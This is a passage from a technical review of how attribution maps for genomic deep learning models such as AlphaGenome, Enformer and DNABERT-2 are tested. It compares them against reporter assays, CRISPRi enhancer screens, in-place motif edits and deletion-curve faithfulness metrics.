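The ratio mostly falls with distance, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Ranking all the variants together by the size of their raw scores separated those with measurable effects from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.56. Rescaling the scores at each locus raised this to 0.59, but with 15 loci the gain could easily be due to chance.

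The practical warning against applying a single cutoff to these raw scores across the genome is sound, but the explanation is less convincing. AlphaGenome was predicting the expression of the real gene, which for the *SORT1* enhancer is 123,000 bases away. In the reporter assay, the same enhancer sits right next to the promoter. A mutation could easily have a large effect in the plasmid and very little effect on the distant gene, and a perfect model would then show the same mismatch. AlphaGenome does underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers, so part of the mismatch is probably a real error, but we cannot tell from these data how much.

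Results in the preprint suggest that the choice of output matters. The spread of AlphaGenome's expression scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and a distance of 100,000 bases, while the spread of its accessibility scores fell only about twofold. Accessibility is a local property, so it is closer to what a reporter assay measures. Weykopf, Bickmore and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*. For the 29 variants they identified that changed reporter activity in a lung cell line, AlphaGenome's predicted changes in gene expression had almost no relation to the measured effects. Its predictions for accessibility, chemical marks and transcription start points did better. These predictions flagged only 9 of the 29 variants, but had the right direction for all nine.

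Comparability between loci matters most to people who search the whole genome. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), released on 8 September, contains predicted effects for all 9 billion possible single-base variants in the human genome. It is in effect an ISM map of all human DNA. The Atlas also gives each variant a summary value, the AVI score. The July preprint tested raw expression scores, so its results do not carry over directly to AVI scores. Kircher and colleagues' measurements cover about three in every million of the variants in the Atlas.

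### What reporter assays miss

A plasmid lacks the chromosome that normally surrounds an enhancer, and the tested elements were at most about 600 bases long, so an attribution map gets no credit for correctly highlighting something further away. The plasmid's construction can also affect the results. When Kircher and colleagues turned the *SORT1* enhancer around, nearly all the mutation effects stayed the same. The exception was a block of 14 bases that had been next to the reporter's promoter, where mutations had raised expression only in the original orientation. The researchers suspect that this stretch was acting as part of the promoter. A map that gave those bases no importance in the genome would score lower on this test, even though it might well be right.

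A mutation's effect can also depend on the type of cell. In the *TERT* promoter, mutations in a site for a repressor of the E2F family raised expression in brain tumour cells but had no such effect in a kidney cell line. Salomon and colleagues used a virus to insert the reporter into the cell's chromosomes instead of leaving it on a plasmid, but the element is still outside its natural position. Only experiments on DNA in its natural position, such as CRISPR screens, avoid that problem.

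Redundancy is a more serious problem for comparing attribution methods. When two motifs are redundant, single-base experiments and ISM both miss them, so the comparison penalizes methods that divide attribution between the two.

For a rough calculation of how this affects the methods compared above, suppose each motif has seven bases and any mutation breaks it. Losing one motif matters only if the other is already broken. In SQUID's simulated library, where each base has a 10 per cent chance of changing, the other motif is broken in $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$ of the copies. A linear surrogate would therefore give each motif a score of about 0.52, close to its Shapley value of 0.5. In Kircher and colleagues' library, with at most 1 per cent of bases changed, the figure is $1 - 0.99^7 \approx 0.07$. ISM gives exactly 0. The assay therefore favours ISM on redundant motifs over methods that look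 at larger changes, and SQUID scored better overall in spite of this.

Weykopf and colleagues tested pairs of nearby variants in all four combinations. One pair was six bases apart on chromosome 17. The original sequence had an activity of 1.47 on a logarithmic scale, and the sequences with only one of the variants had activities of 1.51 and 1.66, so neither variant alone reduced activity. If the effects added up, the sequence with both variants would have an activity of about 1.70, but the measured value was 0.53.

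Such cases may be uncommon, since 9 of the 16 pairs they examined were roughly additive. The two variants may lie in separate sites that can replace each other, or in one site that tolerates a single change but not two. A single-base map, whether computed from a network or measured in cells, would show no effect at either position. Kircher and colleagues' libraries contain many copies with several mutations, but their regression has no interaction terms, so its coefficients cannot show these interactions.

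## Tests against CRISPR experiments in living cells

A reporter assay measures what an enhancer can do when placed next to a reporter gene. Researchers test how the enhancer affects its own gene, which may be tens of thousands of bases away, by silencing it at its normal location in the genome and measuring whether the gene's activity changes. These experiments can test whether an attribution map is right about distant DNA, but they are too coarse to check single bases.

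### How a CRISPRi screen works

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a form of the protein Cas9 that has lost the ability to cut DNA. A short guide RNA leads the protein to a chosen place in the genome, where an attached repressor called KRAB silences the surrounding DNA without changing its letters. Fulco, Nasser and colleagues (2019), in *Activity-by-contact model of enhancer–promoter regulation from thousands of CRISPR perturbations*, used this system to test enhancers of 30 genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The screen for each gene has five steps:

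1. The researchers list the accessible stretches of DNA in a wide region around the gene and design guides for each one. There are 108 to 277 stretches per gene, with a median of 55 guides per stretch.
2. They deliver the guides to millions of cells, about one guide per cell.
3. They label the gene's RNA with fluorescent probes, so that a cell glows more brightly the more copies it contains.
4. A machine sorts the cells into six groups by brightness.
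5. The researchers sequence the guides in each group. If the guides for one stretch turn up mostly in dim cells, silencing that stretch has lowered the gene's activity.

Effects measured in repeated screens had a correlation of 0.94. But KRAB affects everything within about 200 to 500 bases of the guide, enough to cover an enhancer and all its motifs. An attribution map could therefore highlight the wrong motif in the right enhancer and still pass the test, and only editing the bases themselves would reveal the error.

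### The benchmark data

Fulco and colleagues combined their screens with earlier experiments to get 3,863 distal element-gene pairs. Silencing the element significantly changed the gene's activity in 141 pairs, by a median of 22 per cent. Activity fell in 109 of these and rose in 32.

In *A Genome-wide Framework for Mapping Gene Regulation via Cellular Genetic Screens* (2019), Gasperini, Hill and colleagues covered more of the genome by giving each cell a random combination of guides and then sequencing the RNA of individual cells. The sequencing measures the activity of many genes at once, so they didn't have to choose a target gene in advance. They tested 5,920 candidate enhancers in about 255,000 cells and found 664 enhancer-gene pairs, 470 of them with high confidence.

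The current benchmark comes from *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed several of these datasets together and obtained 10,356 element–gene pairs in K562 cells. In 471 pairs, disrupting the element significantly lowered the gene's activity. The other 9,885 count as negatives because the experiment found no decrease, despite good power to detect one of more than 15 to 25 per cent.

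A correct map would be marked wrong on some of these labels. An enhancer with a weak effect can be labelled negative. So can an element that represses its gene, because a pair counts as positive only if perturbing the element reduces the gene's expression. Fulco and colleagues also found 15 positive pairs in which the element probably acts indirectly, by regulating a nearby gene whose product affects the paired gene. A correct map for the paired gene would not highlight that element.

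### Distance as a baseline

To score a predictor, one ranks all the pairs by its output and calculates the auPRC. The chance level is the share of positives, which is 0.028 in the data of Fulco and colleagues and 0.045 in the larger benchmark. Chance is easy to beat because distance alone predicts a great deal. Of the 109 positives in the Fulco data, 84 per cent lie within 100,000 bases of the gene, and 13 per cent of the candidates within that distance are positive. These figures imply that only about one in 190 of the candidates farther away is positive.

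Fulco and colleagues also proposed a simple formula, the activity-by-contact (ABC) score. It estimates the share of gene $G$'s regulation that comes from element $E$:

$$\text{ABC}_{E,G} = \frac{A_E\, C_{E,G}}{\sum_{e} A_e\, C_{e,G}}$$

Activity $A$ combines the element's accessibility with a chemical mark found on active enhancers. Contact $C$ is how often the element touches the gene's promoter in the folded genome. The sum runs over all elements within five million bases. Replacing the measured contact with the inverse of the distance between element and promoter lowered the auPRC only from 0.65 to 0.64.

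Gschwind and colleagues trained a classifier, ENCODE-rE2G, on the CRISPR results and tested it on chromosomes left out of training. The basic version uses accessibility data from the cell type in question and general information about the genome, while the extended version uses 45 features from many assays.

| Ranking | auPRC on 3,863 pairs (2019) | auPRC on 10,356 pairs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.05 |
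| Distance to the gene | 0.39 | |
| ABC score | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| ENCODE-rE2G | | 0.66 |
| ENCODE-rE2G, extended | | 0.74 |

An attribution map based only on distance, with more weight on nearby DNA, could score far above chance on this test. A fair comparison therefore needs a distance baseline or separate results for near and distant pairs.

### Turning Enformer's maps into a ranking

*Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced Enformer and tested its attribution scores against the two CRISPRi datasets of 2019. Enformer takes in 196,608 bases and can use DNA up to about 100,000 bases from the start of a gene, compared with 20,000 for its predecessor, Basenji2.

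The researchers had to reduce a map with one score per base to one number per enhancer-gene pair. Let $f_G$ be the predicted activity at the start of gene $G$ in K562 cells, and let $W_E$ be the 2,000 bases centred on the enhancer. They computed three scores:

- Gradient-times-input: the sum of absolute scores over the window, $\sum_{i \in W_E} |x_i\, \partial f_G / \partial x_i|$.
- ISM applied to the whole window: $|f_G(x^{\text{random}}) - f_G(x)|$, where $x^{\text{random}}$ has a random sequence in place of the 2,000 bases.
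- Attention: the weight that the network's attention layers place on the window when they process the start of the gene, averaged over all layers.

Enformer's scores identified validated pairs better than Basenji2's scores or random scores at almost all distances. They did about as well as the ABC score, and sometimes better, even though the ABC score uses measurements from K562 cells and Enformer's only input is the DNA sequence.

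The win over Basenji2 is less informative for distant enhancers, because Basenji2's gradient scores are exactly zero beyond 20,000 bases and any score better than chance would beat them. The comparison with the ABC score is better evidence that the maps are biologically valid. Gradients computed for the K562 output also ranked the pairs better than gradients computed for all cell types together, which suggests that the network relies on different enhancers in different cells. Attention weights can't show this, since they are the same for every output.

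The auPRC values from this test are not comparable with those in the table above. The Enformer test had about one positive for every four negatives in Fulco and colleagues' data and one for every ten in Gasperini and colleagues' data. Chance auPRC was therefore about 0.20 and 0.09, respectively.

The results also depend on whether the score uses the absolute or the percentage change in predicted activity. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, found that absolute change ranked the pairs slightly better. They point out that absolute change tends to be larger for highly expressed genes. CRISPRi screens have more power to detect effects on those genes, so more of their enhancers are validated. This bias in the assay favors a score based on absolute change.

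### Distant enhancers in Enformer

A network can rank candidate enhancers correctly while getting the size of their effects wrong. If it predicts a change of 3 per cent for every real enhancer and 1 per cent for every other candidate, its ranking is perfect even if the real enhancers account for a fifth of the gene's activity. Karollus and colleagues found something close to this in Enformer.

They simulated the CRISPRi experiments in Enformer. For each enhancer, they shuffled the 2,000 bases around its centre and averaged the change in the gene's predicted activity over 25 shuffles. Silencing a validated enhancer in cells changed the gene's activity by a median of about 20 per cent, while shuffling it in Enformer changed the prediction by a median of about 4 per cent. For about 60 per cent of genes with a validated enhancer, no tested candidate changed the prediction by as much as 10 per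 cent when shuffled.

Part of this gap probably comes from the assay. Enhancers count as validated only if their measured effects pass a significance test, and noise helps some weak enhancers pass by exaggerating their effects. KRAB may also disturb more of the chromosome than shuffling 2,000 bases does. But neither seems likely to explain a fivefold difference, or why the gap grows with distance. Enformer's predicted effects shrink roughly in inverse proportion to distance, while the measured effects of validated enhancers do not.

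Karollus and colleagues moved about 500 validated enhancers to new positions in the input to separate the effect of distance from other differences between enhancers. Enformer's median predicted effect was 16 per cent when the enhancer was 3,000 bases from the gene, 10 per cent at 10,000 bases and about 1 per cent at the edge of the input. They think the same enhancer probably does have less effect from farther away, but that Enformer's predictions follow this rule too uniformly.

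Enformer underestimates the effects of enhancers close to a promoter as well as distant ones. Karollus and colleagues simulated two experiments by other laboratories that placed many promoters in different surroundings. One paired 1,000 promoters with 1,000 enhancers on plasmids, and the other inserted 676 promoters at four places in the genome.

| Share of the variation in expression explained by the promoter alone | Measured | Enformer |
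|---|---|---|
| Promoters paired with enhancers on plasmids | 54% | 90% |
| Promoters inserted at four places in the genome | 55% | 69% |

On the plasmids, Enformer's estimates of promoter strength correlated at 0.81 with the measured values, but its estimates of enhancer strength correlated at only 0.14. Enformer's training data did not include plasmids, so this result is weaker evidence than the CRISPRi comparison.

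These errors come from the network rather than the attribution method, because shuffling an enhancer and rerunning the network directly measures how much the prediction depends on that enhancer. A faithful map of Enformer should therefore give most distant enhancers very low scores. If another method gave them high scores, its map would agree better with the CRISPRi data but describe the network less accurately.

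Karollus and colleagues suggest that the training data contribute to this behaviour. Sequences that look like enhancers are about equally common at every distance from a gene, but far fewer of the distant ones affect it. A network that can't distinguish the distant sequences that affect the gene from those that don't may make smaller errors overall by giving all of them little weight.

### AlphaGenome on the larger benchmark

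AlphaGenome's input of one million bases is long enough to include 465 of the 471 validated pairs in the benchmark of Gschwind and colleagues. Avsec and colleagues report that its auPRC was within 1 per cent of the extended ENCODE-rE2G's, although AlphaGenome had not been trained on any CRISPR results. It also outperformed the older network Borzoi, especially for enhancers more than 10,000 bases from the gene. When the researchers added AlphaGenome's input gradients to the extended classifier, the combination outperformed all previous methods at every range of distances. The gradients therefore contain information about real enhancers that 45 features from laboratory assays lack.

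The final version of AlphaGenome was trained on ordinary tracks from the whole reference genome, and its training data did not include the effects of silencing an enhancer. Because the reference genome includes the DNA in this benchmark, the test doesn't show how well the model's scores would work on DNA it wasn't trained on.

AlphaGenome still underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers, as Enformer did. This may partly explain why its predicted effects for the *SORT1* enhancer varied much less than the effects measured in a reporter assay. Fulco and colleagues cite experiments in which editing this enhancer in liver cells changed the activity of *SORT1*. The enhancer therefore works at its natural distance from the gene, which makes it more likely that AlphaGenome underestimates its effect. Estimating by how much would require knowing the size of the change in those experiments.

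All of these predictors miss some of the same enhancers. Gschwind and colleagues describe three well-studied enhancers of the gene *MYC*, almost two million bases away from it, that ENCODE-rE2G and the other models they tested failed to find. AlphaGenome's input is too short to contain both *MYC* and any of these enhancers.

### Effects that add up to more than 100 per cent

Some researchers have silenced all the candidate enhancers near a gene, one at a time. Gschwind and colleagues looked at 20 such experiments and found ten genes for which the separate effects added up to more than 100 per cent of the gene's activity. This can happen when enhancers strengthen each other.

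Suppose a gene has an activity of 1 without its two enhancers, and each enhancer multiplies the activity by 2.5. With both present, the activity is 6.25. Silencing either one alone lowers it by 60 per cent, to 2.5, so the two separate effects add up to 120 per cent. Silencing both lowers it by 84 per cent, to 1.

If a network has learned this rule exactly, ISM applied to each whole enhancer gives it 60 per cent, in agreement with the experiment. Shapley values, with both enhancers absent as the reference, split the total of 84 per cent into 42 per cent for each. Integrated gradients along a straight line give the same values here. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but only ISM matches the CRISPRi measurement, because both measure the effect of losing one element. The ABC score has the same limitation as the Shapley values, since its shares for one gene always add up to 100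 per cent.

Redundant enhancers are the opposite case. CRISPRi and ISM would both miss them, just as they would miss redundant motifs. Researchers can detect either kind of interaction by silencing two enhancers in the same cell, as Gschwind and colleagues did with pairs of guides at the *MYC* locus.

### Editing motifs in their natural place

Testing a map at the level of motifs requires changing the DNA itself. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* reports such a test in mouse embryonic stem cells. The test used an enhancer in the gene *Btbd11* that contains a poor copy of the joint motif of the factors Oct4 and Sox2, with mismatches in both halves. The paper's model predicted that this copy helps to open up the surrounding DNA and that two single-base changes would stop it from doing so. Making both changes with CRISPR significantly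 reduced accessibility around the motif, though the effect differed slightly from the predicted one.

A catalogue of binding sites could easily leave out such a weak copy, but the edit shows that the model was right about the cell. The experiment also measures the quantity the model predicts, so the test doesn't require guessing how accessibility relates to gene expression.

Destroying a motif is a fairly easy test, because many random changes would also damage an enhancer. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* describes a harder test, in which the researchers tried to strengthen an enhancer. They used BPNet, a network that predicts transcription factor binding at single-base resolution. In mouse stem cells, they replaced a single motif for the factor TEAD4 near the gene *Ezr* with a double motif, chosen so that BPNet predicted more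 binding. When they put the edited cells into mouse embryos, the target gene became more active. BPNet predicted binding and the embryo experiment measured gene activity, so the result supports both the prediction and the idea that TEAD4 binding activates the gene.

Both experiments concern one enhancer that the researchers selected because the model made a clear prediction about it. They show that such predictions can be right, but not how often they are. A systematic test would edit many sites, including some where the map is flat.

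*Retracing and rewriting the evolutionary trajectories of mammalian developmental enhancers* describes an experiment on five natural mouse enhancers. The researchers used gradients from ChromBPNet, a network that predicts accessibility, to choose one base change after another, either to raise or to lower the prediction. The predicted accessibility changed by up to 100-fold. They synthesised the first 50 steps of each series and measured how strongly the sequences drove transcription. The results differed between strengthening and weakening an enhancer, so success at one would not guarantee success at the other. A long series is also a demanding test of the gradients, because each new change starts from a sequence that is less like natural DNA. However, because the researchers tested synthesised copies, the experiment does not show what the same changes would do to the original enhancer in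 its place on the chromosome.

### The direction of an effect

The rankings of enhancer-gene pairs provide little evidence about whether a model can predict if a change will raise or lower a gene's activity. The Enformer test used absolute values for all the gradient and ISM scores, so the network could have predicted that silencing an enhancer raises the gene's activity and still scored as well as if it had predicted a decrease of the same size.

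This kind of error matters a great deal for predicting differences between people. Suppose one common variant accounts for most of the variation in a gene's activity. If the model has the direction of that variant's effect wrong, it will predict low activity for people who have high activity and vice versa, so its predictions will correlate negatively with the measurements. Its attribution map will still look correct if the highest peak is on that variant.

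Researchers can test whether a model predicts the direction of a variant's effect by using expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), places in the genome where people with different variants differ in the activity of a gene. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers use a statistical method called fine-mapping to estimate which one is responsible. In such a test on 49 human tissues, Avsec and colleagues measured how well AlphaGenome separates variants that raise a gene's activity from those that lower it. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. Counting only predictions large enough that 90 per cent have the right direction, AlphaGenome covers 41 per cent of the eQTLs and Borzoi covers 19 per cent.

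AlphaGenome has reduced the problem but not solved it. Its accuracy still falls with distance from the gene, and it predicts the size of an effect even less well than the direction. Across 17,675 fine-mapped variants, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but the correlation dropped to 0.10 when the researchers ignored the signs. Part of the drop may reflect which variants were tested, since eQTLs with very small effects are hard to detect, which narrows the range of sizes.

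When an ISM score has the wrong sign, the model's prediction has the wrong sign too, so a different attribution method can't fix the error. The measurement could still be wrong, because fine-mapping sometimes picks the wrong variant from a group that people inherit together. Editing the single base in cells of the right type would settle such a case.

### Where CRISPR and reporter assays disagree

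A sequence that drives a reporter gene does not necessarily regulate the gene of interest. Hauser, Limbo and colleagues (2026), in *Promoter mutagenesis and a massively parallel reporter screen of the MAPT locus*, used both reporter assays and CRISPRi to test the DNA around *MAPT*, the gene for the protein tau, which forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease. In reporter assays, they found hundreds of active elements in neurons. They chose 14 as likely enhancers of *MAPT*, taking into account reporter activity, distance and contact with the promoter, and silenced each with CRISPRi.

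Only one of the 14, about 113,000 bases from the start of the gene, clearly lowered *MAPT* activity when silenced. Two others affected a neighbouring gene, *KANSL1*. The reporter results could still be right, because an element can be active in the assay but regulate a different gene, or have an effect too small for the CRISPRi experiment to detect. The reporter assays also used a uniform culture of neurons, whereas the CRISPRi experiments used a mixture of neurons and astrocytes.

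CRISPRi can also suggest an effect where there may be none. Silencing another of the 14 regions appeared to lower *MAPT* expression significantly, but the effect disappeared once Hauser and colleagues corrected for the mix of cell types. The silencing probably stopped some cells from becoming neurons, which would leave fewer cells that express *MAPT*. A map that gave the region no importance for *MAPT* might therefore be right, even though it disagreed with the uncorrected result.

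Reporter assays and CRISPRi experiments share a good deal of information. *Massively parallel reporter assay–informed modeling improves prediction of context-specific enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* added reporter activity, predicted from sequence by another network, to the features of ENCODE-rE2G. This improved the prediction of CRISPRi results, so a sequence's ability to drive a reporter helps predict its role in the genome even when accessibility and contact are known.

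The clearest conflict between a reporter assay and a model in the *MAPT* study involves seven neighbouring bases at the end of the gene's first exon, the first stretch of the gene that stays in the finished RNA. Every substitution in these bases raised activity in the reporter assay, but AlphaGenome and another network, PromoterAI, both predicted a strong loss of *MAPT* expression. Hauser and colleagues attribute the difference to disrupted splicing of the real gene, which the reporter assay cannot detect. The seven bases span the point where the cell cuts the RNA, and a third network, SpliceAI, predicts that changing them disrupts the cut.

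If this explanation is right, AlphaGenome's ISM maps would score badly against the reporter data at these bases because the maps correctly describe the gene in its natural place. So far, the evidence for the splicing defect is a model's prediction. Testing that prediction would require editing the bases in neurons and sequencing the RNA that *MAPT* produces.

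## Deletion tests that need no known mechanism

Most networks outside genomics have no planted motifs, catalogued binding sites or cell experiments to compare an attribution map with, so researchers test the map against the model itself. They mask the positions that the map ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. This requires only the model and the map, so it works equally well for DNA, text and images. Because the test compares the map only with the model, a good result is evidence that the map is faithful to the model, but not that it is biologically valid.

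### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots a model's prediction as input positions are masked one step at a time, starting with those ranked most important by the attribution method. In DNA, the usual mask is the letter N, which stands for an unknown base. If the ranking is right, the prediction should drop early, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked input and restores the top-ranked positions first, so the prediction should recover early and a large area is good.

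Researchers who work with text usually report two related scores. Let $x^{-k}$ be the input without its $k$ top-ranked words, let $x^{+k}$ be the input with only those words left, and let $f$ be the probability of the class that the model chose for the full text:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{-k})\big], \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{+k})\big]$$

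In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) set $k$ to 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should preserve it. If $K$ covers every step, comprehensiveness is $f(x)$ minus the average height of the deletion curve.

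All of these scores depend only on how a map ranks the positions. Two maps that rank the bases the same way get the same scores, even if one gives nearly all the credit to its top base and the other spreads the credit more evenly.

### Curves for five transcription factors

Zhou and colleagues drew both curves for the maps in their audit. For CTCF and the model NTv3, masking positions in ISM's order lowered the prediction fastest, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian were slowest. The differences appeared within the first 20 to 50 of the 512 positions. Across all five factors, integrated gradients usually had the smallest deletion area, although that area varied a lot between sequences.

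For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas of all five methods were close to 1, about the worst possible value, which means that the prediction stayed high even when most of the window was masked. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method reliably finds what drives those predictions. But no ranking could do much better if the model recognises these sequences by features spread over the whole window, or if it gives a high score to masked DNA in general.

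### When a fully masked input still counts as bound

A deletion curve only makes sense if removing all the evidence brings the prediction below the decision boundary, here 0.5. Han and Kim point out that one can check this by running the model once on an input of all Ns. They did so for their own fine-tuned models, which did not include NTv3. The last column of the table gives the difference, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), between deleting in the order given by integrated gradients and deleting in random order. Positive values mean that the integrated gradients order worked better.

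| Factor | Real sequences | All N | Random DNA | Advantage over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.596 | 0.303 | −0.13 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.060 | 0.718 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.032 | 0.861 | 2.32 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.946 | 1.02 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.983 | 1.19 |

The CTCF model fails the check because it classifies a window made up entirely of unknown bases (Ns) as bound. In the deletion curve that Han and Kim computed on 200 sequences, the model's prediction starts at 0.676, falls to 0.555 after 32 bases are masked, rises to 0.767 at 128, and ends at 0.596. A moderate number of Ns apparently pushes the model toward predicting binding, so the area under this curve does not measure faithfulness.

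Random deletion lowered the CTCF prediction further at the first step, to 0.401. This may be partly because random deletion scatters the Ns. With 32 random positions out of 512, at least one falls inside a 19-base motif in about 70 per cent of windows, while the maps had located the motif in only about 60 per cent. Random deletion is therefore a harder baseline to beat than it sounds when the model is sensitive to the loss of a single base.

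Masking with random DNA instead of N would work better for CTCF, but it would not solve the problem for the other four factors, because their models score random DNA well above 0.5.

The results for SP1 and TBP are more encouraging than the curves from NTv3. On these models, deleting positions in the map's order clearly beat deleting them in random order, even though the same kind of map almost never highlighted the annotated motif. The maps apparently identified positions outside the motif that the models respond to. This supports Han and Kim's view that the models recognise SP1 and TBP sequences without the motif. It is unclear what the models respond to instead. For SP1, the highest attribution was at position 5, near the edge of the window, while the motif was at position 244.

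### Masking one base can change the neighbouring tokens

Many language models use a tokeniser, which cuts the input into frequent strings of varying length, called tokens, instead of single letters. DNABERT-2 uses one, and its tokens average between four and five bases. If an N replaces a base in the middle of a token, the tokeniser has to cut the surrounding letters differently, so the model receives several new tokens in place of one.

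Han and Kim measured how masking changes the number of tokens in random 512-base sequences. DNABERT-2 split unmasked sequences into an average of 111.5 tokens. The average rose to 142.3 with 20 masked bases, 186.2 with 50 and 445.9 with 300, four times the unmasked count. HyenaDNA tokenizes each base separately, so its count stayed at 513. A deletion curve for HyenaDNA therefore shows the response to lost bases, while one for DNABERT-2 also includes the response to the changed tokenization.

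Han and Kim suggest that this blurs the differences between attribution methods, because the segmentation changes regardless of the order of deletion. They also suggest that it might explain why the areas for SP1 and TBP cluster near 1. That explanation seems doubtful for the areas in the main results of Zhou and colleagues, because those areas come from NTv3 and the measurements concern DNABERT-2.

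Ordinary mutations may cause a similar problem. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) changed 1 per cent of the bases in synthetic DNA and compared the models' internal representations. The similarity score was 0.449 for DNABERT-2 and 0.910 to 0.929 for four versions of its predecessor DNABERT, which reads overlapping words of fixed length. The models also differ in other ways, so the tokeniser may not fully explain the gap.

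Masking whole tokens avoids cutting them apart. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) did this in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, where they compared DNABERT-2 with convolutional networks that read single bases. They masked tokens for DNABERT-2 and single bases for the convolutional networks, but kept the number of masked bases equal in every round. They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, and used an extension called AttnLRP for DNABERT-2's attention layers.

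They tested human promoters and fruit-fly enhancers, masking from 1 to 50 per cent of each sequence. As a further check, they masked the least important positions first, which should hardly affect the prediction. Masking up to 20 per cent this way made only small differences, which were similar in both kinds of model. When they masked the most important positions first, DNABERT-2's prediction generally fell further than the convolutional network's if they replaced the bases with an unknown token or with the complementary bases. When they used random bases, the convolutional network's prediction fell slightly further at 50 per cent masking.

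AttnLRP also assigned much of the relevance to two special tokens that mark the start and end of the input and contain no DNA. Kurth and colleagues left these out before ranking the rest. A deletion test of this kind can therefore confirm the ranking of the bases by relevance, but not how much of the prediction they account for.

### Scores from different models

Kurth and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model have about equally faithful maps. Such a comparison requires masking equal numbers of bases, but this is not sufficient, because the range of possible scores also depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with four toy models, each of which outputs 1 when its four inputs are all set to 1. They remove the inputs one at a time and average the four drops in output. The table gives the lowest and highest averages that any order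 of removal can produce. The middle column gives the mean over all 24 orders, which one can calculate from the formulas.

| Model | Worst order | Random order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (a or b) + 0.3 (c or d) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 (a and b) + 0.3 (c and d) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

A perfect map of the first model scores 0.75 and a perfect map of the second scores 0.90, only because the second model relies on fewer inputs. The last two rows show a more troubling problem, since a random map of the "and" model scores 0.83 while the best possible map of the "or" model scores 0.60. DNA models can easily differ in this way, because some motifs are redundant and others work only together.

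The effect is large in real text classifiers too. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can change the ranking of models considerably. Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order, which is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds orders step by step and keeps only the most promising candidates.

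In the human-promoter test by Kurth and colleagues, DNABERT-2 was 94 per cent accurate and the convolutional network was 84.6 per cent accurate. A more accurate model is often more confident and can therefore drop further, so DNABERT-2's larger drops do not show that its attribution maps are better.

### Inputs that the model never met in training

A window full of Ns is the most extreme case of a general problem. Masked inputs differ from anything in the training data, so the prediction may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks something important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on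 photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network could not use.

Hase and colleagues describe a slightly different problem, which is that the model never learned how to respond to whatever replaces the deleted part of the input. They argue that the cause of a drop in a single trained model's prediction is clear, because someone changed the input. They imagine a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Masking its only word leaves just the mask token, which never occurred in that training. The model still returns a number, but that number depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Any importance score computed from it then reflects these arbitrary factors, while readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from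 the data.

### Scores that reward masking

A deletion test also favours attribution methods that themselves work by masking. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove this for two simple scores in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. The first score records whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The second is the correlation between each word's attribution and the drop in the model's output from removing that word alone. Occlusion, which defines a word's importance as that drop, gets the best possible result on both.

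Comprehensiveness and sufficiency involve removing several words together, so occlusion isn't guaranteed to score best on them. But one can search directly for the removal order that scores best, as Zhou and Shah did with beam search on a film-review classifier.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best score | 0.740 | 0.020 |
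| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The two best standard methods, LIME and Shapley values, remove many combinations of words. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, does worse because reviews are repetitive. If a review calls a film great, superb and beautiful, removing any one of those words changes the model's output little. ISM has the same weakness with redundant motifs.

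Zhou and Shah do not regard this as a flaw in the scores. They ask why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the measure of a good explanation would do anything other than search directly for the explanation that scores best. They report that the explanations found this way also did well on other tests. Their argument depends on whether the score defines importance or only approximates it. If it only approximates importance, a direct search will also exploit any weakness in the approximation, such as the model's strange response to masked text.

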